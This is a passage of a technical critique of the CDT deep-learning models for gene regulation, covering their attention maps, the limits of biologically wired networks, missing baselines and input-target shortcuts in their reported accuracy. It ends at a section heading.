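The first term is the direct route, the second goes through RNA, and only the third follows the whole central dogma. Ota's formula contains only the third term, but software that differentiates the whole model adds up all three. If the terms for some position were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the gradient would be 1, and 5% of it would come from the third term, the route that gives "tracing" its biological meaning. Computing the three terms separately is easy and would show how much of each prediction passes through the layers that the maps describe.

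### CDT-I's nearly identical maps

Ota found that CDT-I's attention profiles correlated above 0.99 between genes, regardless of the genes' functions or expression levels. The weights were also nearly uniform along the DNA.

He sharpened the weights in his main example with a temperature of 0.3 to make any peaks visible. He divided the attention scores by 0.3 before the softmax, which is the same as raising each weight to the power of 3.3 and rescaling. A position with 10% more weight than its neighbours then appears to have 37% more. The positions keep the same ranking, but the plot no longer shows how small the differences between their weights were.

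If every gene receives almost the same mixture from the DNA, the layer adds almost the same vector to every gene, and this vector summarizes the window. When CDT-I predicts that one enhancer affects two genes differently, the difference must then arise mostly elsewhere, for instance in the output layer, which has separate parameters for each gene.

The attention peaks are about as far from the enhancer as they would be if the model had learned nothing about distance. Across 100 validation samples, they were 30,100 bases away on average, and 82% were within 50,000 bases. Ota considers this consistent with typical distances between enhancers and promoters. But the window extends only 57,344 bases in each direction, so peaks scattered over it at random would be 28,700 bases from the centre on average, with 87% within 50,000.

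The top 20 positions by attention weight and the top 20 by gradient had 2.2 positions in common on average. Chance would give about 0.45 (20 × 20 / 896), so the two measures are related, but weakly. Because the weights are almost flat, very small differences decide which positions make the top 20. The poor match may therefore reflect an unstable ranking rather than weights and gradients carrying different information about the cell.

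The heads in CDT-I's DNA self-attention layers also differed. Some concentrated on a few positions, while others spread their weight over the whole window. Ota averages the heads for his plots and acknowledges that this may hide meaningful patterns. Gradients avoid the problem because they combine the effects of all heads on the output.

He says the cross-attention is uniform because the RNA vectors are the same in every sample and because the window doesn't include the starts of the genes. The first reason explains why a gene's query never changes between samples, but not why 2,360 genes with different vectors ended up with the same profile. The second is a better explanation, because a layer can't learn to match genes to their own DNA if that DNA is absent.

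CDT-II's measured expression removes the first cause but not the second. Its queries now vary between cells, and its cross-attention has clear peaks along the DNA, with the highest weights at promoters and CTCF sites. But every gene could have the same peaks. The correlation between different genes' profiles would settle this. It was above 0.99 in CDT-I, and Ota doesn't report it for CDT-II. He does report that *GFI1B*'s weights correlate at 0.75 on average between cells, but those weights are from the RNA self-attention layer. His clustering of genes by their cross-attention doesn't show that the profiles differ much either, because he kept the top 5% of links between genes, and there would be a top 5% even if every pair correlated above 0.99.

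### The *FNDC5* enhancer

Ota's fullest attempt to infer a mechanism from CDT-I concerns *FNDC5*, the gene for a hormone that muscles release during exercise. He chose it because it had the largest measured effect among the 996 validation samples. Silencing an enhancer 726,000 bases away lowered the gene's expression by 1.31 on a natural-log scale, or about 73%. He wanted to know how the enhancer could act from so far away.

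The sharpened attention map peaked 47,400 bases from the enhancer, on the side away from *FNDC5*, where ENCODE lists a CTCF site and a possible enhancer. The gradient peak was 56,700 bases from the enhancer on the side towards the gene, at the CTCF site that Ota proposed as a loop anchor. His evidence that the enhancer and *FNDC5* touch came from Hi-C, a method that chemically links stretches of DNA lying close together in the nucleus and counts the linked pairs. The enhancer and *FNDC5* were also in the same topologically associating domain, a region whose parts touch each other more than they touch DNA outside it.

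The loop is a reasonable hypothesis, and Ota calls it one. He notes that it rests on a single case, that contact doesn't prove the CTCF site responsible, and that other features at the position could account for its gradient. The Hi-C evidence has a more basic problem. It concerns contact between the enhancer and the gene, and the CRISPRi screen had already shown that this enhancer affects this gene, so some contact was likely whichever of the 896 positions had the largest gradient. If the gradient had peaked where the attention did, the same Hi-C map would have seemed to confirm that site instead. Testing the CTCF site would require checking whether the site itself touches DNA near *FNDC5*, where the other end of the loop should be. CDT-I can't be used for this because that end is far outside its window.

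The site lies between the enhancer and *FNDC5*, which also fits poorly with part of the proposal. Ota suggests that the site may be the boundary of a domain containing both, but a boundary there would put them in different domains. The site could still be a loop anchor that draws the nearby enhancer along with it.

The attention peak has an even weaker connection to *FNDC5*. Since the profiles of different genes correlate above 0.99, the same peak would appear in almost any other gene's row for this window. It reflects the DNA around the enhancer and gives almost no information about the target gene.

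### Could the "two windows" reading be wrong?

Ota interprets attention as showing what the model takes into account and gradients as showing what determines its prediction, so he expects these two ways of examining the mechanism to give different results. In the *FNDC5* case, he argues that neither peak is necessarily wrong, because both may belong to the same domain.

This reading is hard to refute as it stands. If the two lists of positions had matched, the match would have looked like confirmation, and since they differ, they are called complementary. The biological argument has the same problem. Ota thinks the attention peak probably shares a domain with the enhancer because it is only 47,000 bases away, but no position in the window is more than about 57,000 bases away, so the same argument would apply to a peak anywhere in the window.

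One could test the idea by specifying what effect "taking into account" a position should have. If a position provides context, replacing its DNA vector with an average one should change how strongly the prediction depends on other positions, even if the prediction hardly changes. If neither changes, the large weight played no role that needs explaining.

The gradient peak is easier to test. It is only about five positions from the edge of the window, where a model could behave oddly for reasons unrelated to biology. Recomputing the gradient with the window shifted by 20,000 bases would show whether the peak stays with the CTCF site or with the edge. Deleting the site in K562 cells would test the biological claim, provided the prediction was made beforehand. If the loop hypothesis is right, *FNDC5* expression should fall. But CTCF can also keep an enhancer and a promoter apart, and if a rise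 in expression were counted as success for that reason, the experiment couldn't refute much.

CDT-III includes a broader comparison that could have failed. For 25 genes, Ota compared how often the 20 DNA positions with the most attention touched the gene's promoter with how often 20 random positions did. The high-attention positions had 1.30 times as much contact on average. The ratio was above 1 for 16 genes, and a fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 25 tosses about 11% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gave a p-value of 0.020, and a permutation test gave 0.088. *GFI1B* and *TFRC* had no usable Hi-C data.

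Distance could explain at least some of this excess. These windows centre on the promoter, and contact falls quickly with distance from it. CDT-III also starts from CDT-II, which gives promoters especially high weights. Random positions are farther from the promoter on average, so they would have less contact even if attention had learned nothing about folding. The control should use positions at matching distances from the promoter.

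Ota also says that the model gives high attention to the CTCF sites that touch the promoter and not to the rest, citing *CD55*, where three of four sites are in the top tenth of positions by attention. His tables don't show this as a general pattern. For *CD19*, all four CTCF sites are in the top tenth, yet the positions with the most attention have only 0.34 times as much contact with the promoter as random ones. For *IL21R*, only two of six sites are in the top tenth, yet the positions with the most attention have 2.20 times as much contact as random ones.

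## Whether a built-in structure fixes what the parts of a network represent

Ota's second premise, that training gives each part of a model the role of its counterpart in the cell, is older than CDT. Since about 2018, biologists have been building neural networks whose connections follow known biology. They have since retrained some of these networks many times, and randomly rewired others to see what the biology contributes. Most of these networks don't use attention. Their nodes are the parts that are supposed to have biological meaning, and each node holds a single number computed from the network's inputs.

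### How a node gets its name

In an ordinary layer, every node receives input from every node in the layer before. A biologically wired layer removes most of these connections with a mask:

h_j = f(Σ_i M_ji W_ji x_i + b_j)

Here x_i is the value of node i in the earlier layer, h_j is the value of node j in the next, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. The mask entry M_ji is 1 if a database lists i as belonging to j, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b, but not the mask M. As *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* explains, successive layers can follow a hierarchy in this way, from genes to narrow biological processes to broad ones. Each node is named after the database entry whose members it is connected to.

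DCell, an early example, predicts how fast yeast grows from its genes. *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (2018) reports that 484 of DCell's named subsystems (21%) account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth, and presents the model as a way to investigate molecular mechanisms. P-NET, which Elmarakeby and colleagues published in 2021, predicts whether a prostate cancer is metastatic. According to *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, each gene in P-NET has three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and lost copies, and the genes feed into five layers of pathways from the Reactome database. After training, each node gets a score for how much it contributed to the predictions, and researchers read the score as the importance of that gene or pathway in the disease.

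The mask does guarantee something. A node for cholesterol metabolism can't use a gene unless the database connects that gene to cholesterol metabolism. But the mask leaves open what the node computes from the genes it has. Suppose f is the function tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Then

v · tanh(wx) = (−v) · tanh(−wx)

so a network can reverse the sign of a node's incoming and outgoing weights without changing any prediction. The node would be positive when the pathway is active in one training run and negative in another.

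Lieftinck (2025), in *From Latent to Blatant Space*, found this in practice. He trained a network with nodes for 623 biological processes to compress and reconstruct the activity of 1,000 genes in 9,797 tumours. For a given type of cancer, much the same nodes had large values in every training run, but their signs varied between runs, so he warns against reading a negative value as inhibition. Some nodes did separate the cancers one would expect, such as those for cholesterol and bile acid metabolism, which distinguished liver cancer from the rest. This supports the nodes' names, though perhaps only weakly, because a node that receives only genes involved in making bile acid will probably have different values in liver tissue whatever it computes from them.

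### Different runs, different explanations

Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, studied the stability of such readings in more detail. In their networks, each hidden node stands for a protein or gene, and each connection stands for a documented regulatory relationship. One network used a cell's gene expression to predict whether the T cell receptor, a surface protein that immune cells use to detect foreign molecules, had been stimulated. It achieved an AUC of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

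In a cell, this signal starts at the receptor and reaches the genes last. The network computes in the opposite direction, because gene expression is what researchers can measure. So even ideal weights would show which proteins are informative about the stimulus, rather than how strongly one protein acts on the next.

Fortelny and Bock also simulated a small network in which two hidden nodes had equally good information. Across repeated training runs, the importance of one node had a correlation of −0.79 with the importance of the other. When one node was important in a run, the other tended not to be, and the predictions were equally good either way. They fixed this with dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training so that the network can't depend on any single one. This raised the correlation to 0.99. In the T cell network, switching off 10% of the nodes raised the median correlation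 of node importance between runs from 0.74 to 0.91, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Dropout makes the reading repeatable but not necessarily correct. If only one of two redundant proteins carries the signal in the cell, a network that divides the importance between them will be wrong in the same way every time.

P-NET's importance scores for its nodes are less stable than the published ones suggest. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained it 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy was comparable, and many nodes kept similar scores, but in two of the pathway layers, the top-ranked node in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. DTox, which predicts the toxicity of chemical compounds, was much less stable. The correlation between the importance scores from two of its runs ranged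 from −0.98 to 0.98. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biologically wired models and found only one whose developers had trained it in replicates.

### Importance that comes from the wiring

A score that stays the same across runs may still have little to do with the disease. Biological databases contain a few hubs with many connections and many nodes with few, and a hub receives more information regardless of the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this effect by altering the patients' data so that every gene predicted metastasis perfectly. Since all genes were now equally informative, any difference between the nodes' scores had to come from the wiring. The scores differed clearly, and the differences recurred in all the retrained networks.

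They also tried the reverse, assigning the labels "metastatic" and "primary" to patients at random. The network had nothing real to learn, and its accuracy on new patients fell to about chance. Its importance scores were still reproducible, about as large as those from the real labels, and correlated with them at 0.48. P-NET adjusts its scores for the number of direct neighbours a node has, but this isn't enough, because the scores follow the number of nodes whose information can reach that node by any path.

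To correct for the wiring, Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted the scores from the shuffled data. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, stayed well above this background, while *TP53* fell below it. They then trained P-NET separately on four kinds of cancer. The correction lowered the correlations between the importance scores for different cancers from between 0.55 and 0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47, so much of the similarity that had looked biological came from the shared wiring.

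The correction can also go too far. *TP53* belongs to many pathways, which inflates its score, but a gene may belong to many pathways because it matters in many cancers. A gene with a negative corrected score may still be important, because the score shows only that the network gives no evidence of importance beyond the gene's position.

Fortelny and Bock had corrected their T cell network in a similar way, with one of the better successes for this approach. The corrected scores picked out the protein complex NF-κB and several members of the MAP kinase family, all with known roles in T cell signalling. Other machine-learning methods, which ranked genes by how useful their expression was, missed these regulators because their RNA levels can stay the same when the proteins become active. But the receptor and ZAP70, a protein close to it, could not be assessed because they sit at the top of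 the network, where all paths meet, and received the maximum score on both real and control data.

### Networks with random wiring

If the biology in the wiring matters, a network with random connections should do worse. Two studies tested this on P-NET and reached different conclusions. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, shuffled the connections while keeping their total number, and trained 30 networks with each wiring. The shuffled networks were significantly worse at predicting metastasis. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, found no significant difference, with an AUC of 0.899 for the real wiring and 0.887 to 0.896 for random wiring, depending on which connections they shuffled.

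The two tests differ in ways that could explain this. Pedersen and colleagues used one fixed division into training and test patients and varied the starting weights. Caranzano and colleagues drew 20 divisions, which made the results vary by about 0.02, enough to hide a small benefit. They also kept each node's number of connections, so their random networks were closer to the original. If P-NET benefits partly from having hubs of the right size, their random networks would keep that benefit, while a more thorough shuffle would lose it.

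Caranzano and colleagues tested 15 models, including P-NET, and none did significantly better with its real wiring than with random wiring. Three did significantly better with random wiring, though by small margins, such as 0.897 against 0.892 for the cancer model DeepKEGG. The researchers conclude that the benefit of these designs comes from sparsity, meaning that most connections are absent, which helps when there are thousands of genes and few patients. They also varied the sparsity of five models directly, and the level that the databases impose was never better than the best arbitrary level.

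Other comparisons favour the real wiring, with qualifications. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* reports that a true biological graph improved performance by 24% on average (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%), although the randomised version still beat several standard networks. Lieftinck's network reconstructed gene activity better with real connections than with random ones, but did not separate cancer types any better. In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, shuffling the connections increased the squared error for most of the four cognitive tests that the model predicts, but some of the altered networks had slightly lower absolute error than the original on three of the four. Squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily, so the real wiring may have helped mainly with those.

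Few developers run such tests. The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* covers 86 papers, and only 22 compare their model with another biologically informed design.

None of these comparisons directly measures whether a node represents what it is named after. Real wiring can improve predictions by grouping related genes, even if the node that receives them computes something other than their pathway's activity. Equal accuracy with real and random wiring doesn't show that the names are wrong either. Caranzano and colleagues also tested interpretation by ranking DeepKEGG's input features by importance. Of the top 100, 21 were linked to tumours when the wiring was real and 20 when it was random. This shows that the method can find relevant genes without biological wiring, but the test covers only the inputs, whose names were never in doubt. Hidden nodes usually can't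 be checked against measurements, because nobody has measured pathway activity in the same patients.

The choice of biological structure affects what a network learns. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a graph attention network built from a different database of relationships between genes. The two had similar overall accuracy, but their predicted probabilities of metastasis differed by at least 10% for 50 of 102 patients, and the differences persisted after both networks were retrained. Both designs are based on biological knowledge, so that basis is not enough to make a network's account of a patient correct.

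### One stage or two in CDT-III

To argue for biological structure, Ota compares the two-stage CDT-III with its five single-stage variants. The variants predicted RNA much worse, so he concludes that "architectural design must respect the spatial and functional organization of the cell".

The variants differed in how heavily the training loss weighted proteins relative to RNA. The table lists them by number of training epochs (passes through the training data).

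| Design | Weight of the protein loss | Epochs | RNA correlation per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 1.0 | 148 | 0.19 |
| One stage | 0.11 | 209 | 0.24 |
| One stage | 0.001, rising to 0.01 | About 300 | 0.30 |
| One stage | 0.05 | 386 | 0.35 |
| One stage | 0.01 | 472 | 0.37 |
| Two stages (CDT-III) | 0.1 | Up to 800, after CDT-II's own training | 0.64 |

CDT-III started from CDT-II, which already had a correlation of 0.64, while the one-stage variants had to relearn the fusion layer because theirs took in three pooled vectors instead of two. Ota attributes the failure to this, and adds that CDT-II needed more than 500 epochs to reach even 0.57 from scratch. No one-stage variant trained for that long, and those that trained longer always did better. Longer training may not be the reason, since a run that is still improving also tends to continue for longer. But the pattern is what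 one would expect if the variants had more left to learn.

The difference in shape was probably avoidable too. Let x be the pooled DNA and RNA vectors placed end to end, p the pooled protein vector, and W the matrix by which CDT-II's fusion layer first multiplies x. A one-stage model could start with the matrix [W 0], which has zeros in the columns for protein:

[W 0] multiplied by (x, p) = Wx + 0p = Wx

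If the later parts of the layer keep their shape, this model starts with exactly the same RNA predictions as CDT-II and can then learn to use the proteins. Its final accuracy could be fairly compared with CDT-III's.

Even that would only compare one stage with two, without testing whether the biological order matters. Any design that keeps CDT-II intact and adds a protein module can load all the old weights, even if that module draws on DNA and ignores RNA. To show that the cell's order matters, Ota would need to train several two-stage designs from scratch for equally long, some in the wrong order. The existing comparison shows that pretrained weights are valuable, but it gives no reason to think that the second stage represents what happens in the cytosol.

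### Training a unit to match its name

The most direct way to encourage explanatory structure during training, as Posner and colleagues advise, is to train a unit to predict the thing it is named after. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their networks first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing or bone spurs in an X-ray of a knee, and then use only those concepts to predict the species of the bird or the severity of the arthritis. Their accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks, and it improved when someone corrected their mistakes about the concepts, so the final prediction did depend on the concepts in roughly the intended way. Pathway nodes defined only by their wiring have never been tested this well, because there are no correct values to insert.

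Labels don't fully fix what a unit represents either. A unit for "black wings" usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it outputs 0.91 for black-winged birds of one species and 0.97 for those of another. A person reads both as "yes", and the unit scores perfectly on its concept, but the next layer can use the difference to distinguish the species. The unit then carries information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called leakage.

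A simple task makes leakage easy to detect. Suppose a network must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". For every other digit, the correct value of both concepts is 0, so those values can't distinguish a 3 from an 8. If the network still does better than chance on those digits, the units for the two concepts must be carrying other information. Researchers can also round each unit's output to 0 or 1 and see whether accuracy falls, or replace the outputs with the true labels. If using the true labels makes the final prediction worse, the later layer was probably relying on the leaked information.

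Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that such units encode more than their concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it. Training encourages this leakage most when the named concepts are not enough for the task, because the extra information then reduces the error most. Biological databases are incomplete in this way. P-NET's pathway nodes have no labels that would train them to represent the pathways they are named after, and if the databases lack a relationship that matters for metastasis, training will use the available connections to compensate.

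### Physical equations around a neural network

In hydrology, unlike in most of these biological models, researchers can check an internal variable against data that was not used in training. Hybrid hydrological models describe a river's catchment as a set of stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Physical equations govern how water moves between the stores, and a neural network sets some of the parameters from the weather. The models are trained only on the river's flow, so researchers can compare the "soil" store with soil moisture data to test whether it behaves like soil.

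For a single store holding S millimetres of water, the equations might be

S(t + 1) = S(t) + rain − evaporation − outflow  
outflow = k(t) · S(t)

The first equation is a hard constraint, because water can't appear or vanish. The second leaves the network much freedom if it can choose a new k every day. A store of 100 mm with k = 0.02 releases 2 mm of water, and so does a store of 50 mm with k = 0.04. The river flow is right in both cases, although one of the stores is wrong by a factor of two.

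In *To Bucket or not to Bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested how far a recurrent network can compensate for a poor built-in structure, using catchments in Great Britain. They joined the network to a well-tested set of equations, and then to deliberately poor ones. One poor version had a single water store, and another arranged its stores in an order that makes no physical sense. The network compensated for these faults by adjusting the equations' parameters. The researchers therefore advise against choosing between such models by how well they predict river flow.

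With the well-tested equations, however, the soil store followed independent estimates of soil moisture that were not used in training. In *Differentiable, Learnable, Regionalized Process-Based Models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the model's evaporation and its share of river water coming from underground also agreed fairly well with other estimates. In both cases, the built-in structure gave internal variables their intended meaning. But soil is wetter after rain and in winter, so even a crude store would follow soil moisture to some extent. A good test should therefore measure how much better the right equations do than the wrong ones.

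Later work gives more reason for doubt. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves et al., 2025) measured how much the equations and the network each contribute to hybrid models of this kind. Most of the performance came from the network, and the equations often added little or made the task harder.

The first equation constrains what S represents more than the second does. If the rain is known, the outflow matches the river and the evaporation is about right, then every change in S is determined and only its starting level is unknown. If there are several stores, the equation determines the total but not how it is divided between soil and groundwater. That division depends on the rest of the structure, which has to be right before training begins. Predictive accuracy can't show whether the structure is right, because the network can compensate for errors in it.

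### Why CDT's layers are less constrained

CDT mostly lacks the features that, judging by the bird and catchment models, would make the name of its DNA-to-RNA layer more trustworthy. A concept bottleneck computes the final prediction only from the named units, but DNA information in CDT can bypass the cross-attention layer, as the previous section showed. The cognitive-decline model, which has extra nodes with unrestricted connections alongside its biological ones, shows how much such a route can matter. When its developers removed the biological links between types of data, the error rose clearly for two of the tests but stayed close to the original for the other two, with information still passing through the extra nodes.

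CDT's training also does not include any correct values for the attention weights. Ota could supply some, for instance by rewarding the model for giving large weights to enhancers that CRISPRi has already linked to a gene. The attention map could not then be credited with discovering those links, but he could leave other known links out of training and check whether the map shows them. Leakage would still be possible, because weights of 0.02 and 0.03 might both count as correct but carry different information to later layers.

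The fixed total of each gene's weights looks like the conservation of water, but it corresponds to no law in the cell, where one enhancer can become more active without any other becoming less so. A more useful constraint would be to compute each gene's predicted change only from its own row:

predicted change in gene g = Σ_p (weight of position p for gene g) × (value at position p)

Each term would then be that position's exact contribution to the prediction, if earlier layers had not mixed the positions. Such a model would probably predict less well than CDT-II, because it could not pass the effect of one gene on another through the pooled vector. It could still give weight to the wrong enhancer when several are always active together. But its weights and values would have a fixed role in the prediction, which the order of CDT's layers does not ensure.

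## What high accuracy and agreement with known biology prove

Ota's fourth premise is that accurate predictions and agreement with known biology confirm the other three. They can do this only if a model that had learned nothing about regulation would have done worse. Each result therefore needs a comparison with a simple rule or an untrained model, and most of Ota's results lack one.

### The reported scores

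| Model | What it predicts | Correlation with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| CDT-I | Effects of enhancers, 996 enhancer-gene pairs | 0.503 |
| CDT-II | RNA changes in single cells | 0.64 |
| CDT-II | RNA changes averaged per silenced gene | 0.84 |
| CDT-III | RNA changes averaged per silenced gene | 0.843 |
| CDT-III | Protein changes in single cells | 0.43 |
| CDT-III | Protein changes averaged per silenced gene | 0.969 |

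To calculate the averaged scores, Ota averages the predicted and measured changes over all cells in which CRISPRi silenced the same gene, correlates the two averages across genes or proteins, and takes the mean correlation over the five held-out genes. For *CD52*, CDT-III also predicted the right direction for all 29 proteins whose levels changed noticeably.

A correlation of 0.503 means that CDT-I accounts for about a quarter of the variance in enhancer effects. Ota describes this as 63% of a theoretical ceiling of 0.797, which is the correlation between the average expression of 10,492 genes in two separate K562 experiments. But CDT-I predicts effects, which are small differences between expression levels and may be much harder to reproduce than the levels themselves. A model can also exceed the agreement between two noisy experiments. If each experiment equals the truth plus independent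 noise of the same size, and the two correlate at r, then a perfect prediction of the truth correlates with either one at √r, which is 0.89 for r = 0.797. So it isn't remarkable that CDT-II's 0.84 exceeds the agreement between experiments, as Ota points out.

Ota also reports that learning to predict proteins improved the RNA predictions, from 0.804 to 0.843. The 0.804 comes from the copy of CDT-II that CDT-III started from. The latest CDT-II paper gives 0.84, so two copies of CDT-II differ by almost as much as the improvement. Ota also trained the CDT-II layers further while he added the proteins. To show that the proteins caused the improvement, he would need to train CDT-II for just as long without them.

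### What the model has not seen

The five held-out genes are new to CDT-II only as targets of silencing. The 2,361 genes whose changes it predicts are the same in training and validation. Before CDT-II predicts how *JUN* changes after the silencing of *GFI1B*, it was trained on the measured change in *JUN* in 13,620 other cells. It could easily have learned *JUN*'s average level, how much that level varies and how often the measurement misses it.

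CDT-I has a similar overlap. Ota divided the data by enhancer, so a gene in the validation pairs can also occur in training pairs with other enhancers, and the model's input identifies the gene. A useful baseline would predict each gene's average effect in the training pairs. However, CDT-I's RNA and protein inputs are the same for every sample, so they can't contain the answer. In this respect, its score of 0.503 is easier to trust than the later, higher scores.

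### How the target follows from the input

CDT-II might be predicting largely by copying each gene's own expression from the input and subtracting a constant. A worked example shows how well this shortcut could do. If x is the gene's expression in the cell after CRISPRi has acted, the input is the natural logarithm of x + 1 and the target is

log₂((x + 1) / (m + 1))

where m is the gene's average in undisturbed cells. The table shows a gene with an m of 3.

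| Expression in the cell (x) | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.08 | 1 |
| 15 | 2.77 | 2 |

When x is 7, the target is log₂(8/4) = 1. In every row, the target equals the input multiplied by 1.443, minus 2. The 1.443 converts natural logarithms to base 2, and the 2 is log₂(3 + 1). Only the number subtracted differs between genes, and the training cells provide ample data for learning it.

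This rule uses no DNA and no relation between genes, yet it would predict every change in every cell exactly, with a correlation of 1. The exact match follows from how Ota defines the input and the target. For any given gene, the levels and changes differ only by a fixed scale and a constant, though he calls them different quantities. His papers don't report a baseline like this rule.

CDT-II scores 0.64 in single cells, so it doesn't apply the rule perfectly. This is probably because it condenses each cell into 512 numbers before predicting 2,361 changes, so it can't pass every gene's value through separately. It could still pass on a rough copy that keeps the genes contributing most to the training error.

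Ota gives two more arguments that CDT-II learned regulation. The first is that the correlation fell to 0.36 when he used 9,335 genes instead of 2,361, whereas he would expect a model that memorises input patterns to benefit from more genes. But rough copying would also get worse with more genes, because the same 512 numbers would have to carry four times as many values, many of them noisy. The second is that CDT-II scored almost the same on training cells (0.65) as on validation cells (0.64), which he attributes to the match between its structure and biology. A copying rule would also score about the same on both, since it works equally well whichever gene CRISPRi silenced. CDT-I also follows the central dogma but can't copy, and its correlation dropped from 0.65 in training to 0.503 in validation.

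One of Ota's results for CDT-III is hard to explain unless the model copies from its input. Among the 131 cells in which CRISPRi silenced *CD52*, the predicted and measured changes in *CD52* RNA correlated at 0.952. All these cells have the same DNA input, so the DNA can't explain why their predictions differ. Much of the difference between their measurements is probably chance, because the method captures only some of a cell's RNA molecules. Other genes' values are little help in predicting how many *CD52* molecules were captured in a particular cell, but the input also includes the cell's own *CD52* value. Ota presents the result as a correct prediction of silencing's direct effect on its target.

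### Changes in cells that nobody disturbed

A second shortcut doesn't even need the cell's expression. Suppose CRISPRi has no effect on a gene, and its measured expression is 0 in half of all cells and 6 in the other half. The average is 3, so the targets are

log₂(1/4) = −2 and log₂(7/4) = 0.81

Their average is −0.60, so the gene seems to have lost about a third of its expression, although nothing happened to it. This is because Ota takes the logarithm of expression in each perturbed cell, but averages expression across the undisturbed cells before taking the logarithm. The average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, and the gap is wider for genes that vary more between cells. A gene that stayed at 3 in every cell would have an average change of zero.

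Measured expression varies a great deal between cells. *scDEBART*, which proposes another model for predicting the effects of silencing, notes that many genes appear silent because of measurement limits. Each gene therefore has its own built-in offset, which recurs no matter which gene CRISPRi silences. Since silencing one gene leaves many others nearly unchanged, these offsets may make up much of the average pattern that CDT-II has to predict. They may also contribute to the widespread falls in RNA that Ota reports after *CD52* is silenced.

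A fixed list of 2,361 numbers, each gene's average target in the training cells, would reproduce the offsets. It would give the same prediction for *GFI1B* as for *CD52* and contain no information about either. Its score would be easy to check, because Ota has published the single-cell target values and the trained weights online (*CDT2-data*, uploaded by nobusama17). If the list reached a correlation near 0.8, we could infer little about regulation from CDT-II's 0.84. If it reached 0.3, something else would have to explain most of CDT-II's score, though copying would still be a candidate.

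### The same problem with proteins

CDT-III has the same relationship between input and target for proteins. It receives the cell's measured level of each protein, p, and must predict how far that level is from the average in undisturbed cells, p − c. The rule is even simpler here because the levels are already on the right scale and c is constant for each protein.

In single cells, CDT-III falls far short of this rule, with a correlation of 0.43 across the 65 proteins that K562 cells express at detectable levels. For each protein separately, the correlation across cells is only 0.28. Ota attributes the gap between these figures and the averaged 0.969 to measurement noise that cancels out over many cells, leaving the true regulatory response. Averaging does cancel noise, but it would also preserve any shift that all the perturbed cells share, which the model could have learned from the training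 cells.

One could tell these apart by scoring the predictions for *CD52* against the measured proteins for *GFI1B*, *TFRC* and the other held-out genes, which have very different functions. If these mismatched pairs still correlated at 0.9 or more, the 0.969 would mostly reflect a common shift. If they correlated much less, the model would be predicting something specific to each gene, but we still wouldn't know whether it got this from the protein input.

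The 29 correct directions for *CD52* also need careful interpretation. Random guessing, which would get all 29 right about once in 537 million attempts, is the wrong baseline because the input includes the protein levels after silencing. Even a rule that doesn't use those levels might do well. The six largest measured changes were all increases, so always answering "up" would get at least those right. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* (Sun, Zhu and Chen, 2026) evaluates a more suitable kind of baseline, a majority vote for each gene. For CDT-III, it would predict the direction in which each protein most often moved in training.

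Ota also compares the proteins with the side effects of alemtuzumab, an antibody drug that targets CD52, and finds a match for five of seven. The matching is loose. A rise in one antibody receptor, FCGR2A, counts towards both thyroid disease and a loss of platelets. For infections, he cites rises in CD58 and TFRC, which he explains as responses to the loss of lymphocytes, the immune cells that the drug destroys. But the experiment used a culture of leukaemia cells, with no lymphocytes to lose, so this can't be why the two proteins rose. A fair test would fix the links between proteins and side effects in advance and check how many side effects of unrelated drugs the same proteins appear to explain.

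### Enformer and the regulatory sites

The agreement between CDT-II's attention and known regulatory DNA doesn't depend on the relation between input and target, but it is weakened as evidence because Enformer's vectors probably mark CTCF sites before CDT-II begins to learn. They probably mark the other features in the comparison too, since Ota says he chose Enformer because it was trained on open chromatin and histone marks (chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA). His statistical tests make it very unlikely that the overlap is a coincidence, but they can't show whether the information came from Enformer or from the CRISPRi data.

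Two controls would test Ota's reply that CDT-II's own trained layers transform these vectors considerably, and he reports neither.

The first test is to keep Enformer's vectors, fill all of CDT-II's layers with random numbers, and measure how often the largest attention weights fall on CTCF sites, repeating this for perhaps 100 random starts. Regulatory DNA is a minority of each window, and its vectors probably differ from the rest, so even random layers might give it unusually large attention weights in some starts and unusually small ones in others. If many starts came close to the trained model's enrichment, that enrichment could have arisen without the model learning anything about regulation.

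The second control would be to train the model normally but with shuffled labels, giving each cell the DNA from around a randomly chosen silenced site instead of its own. The model could then learn nothing about which DNA affects which genes. If its attention still favoured CTCF sites, the enrichment wouldn't be evidence that the model trained on correct labels had learned this either. This is a realistic possibility, since the importance scores of P-NET, the cancer network, were reproducible even with shuffled diagnoses.

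Ranking the positions by Enformer's predictions of CTCF binding would also help. If that ranking matched the known sites as well as the attention map does, a biologist could use Enformer directly. CDT-II could still have learned which CTCF sites matter for a particular gene, but an average enrichment over 28 windows doesn't test that.

Ota attributes CDT-III's higher CTCF enrichment to protein training, which he thinks directs attention to the DNA that matters for proteins. This explanation also lacks a comparison with additional training without proteins. Half of the 27 genes with CTCF sites already have the maximum score of 10. Many have only two to four sites, so moving a single site into or out of the top tenth can change a gene's score by several points.

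### What the gradient correlation measures

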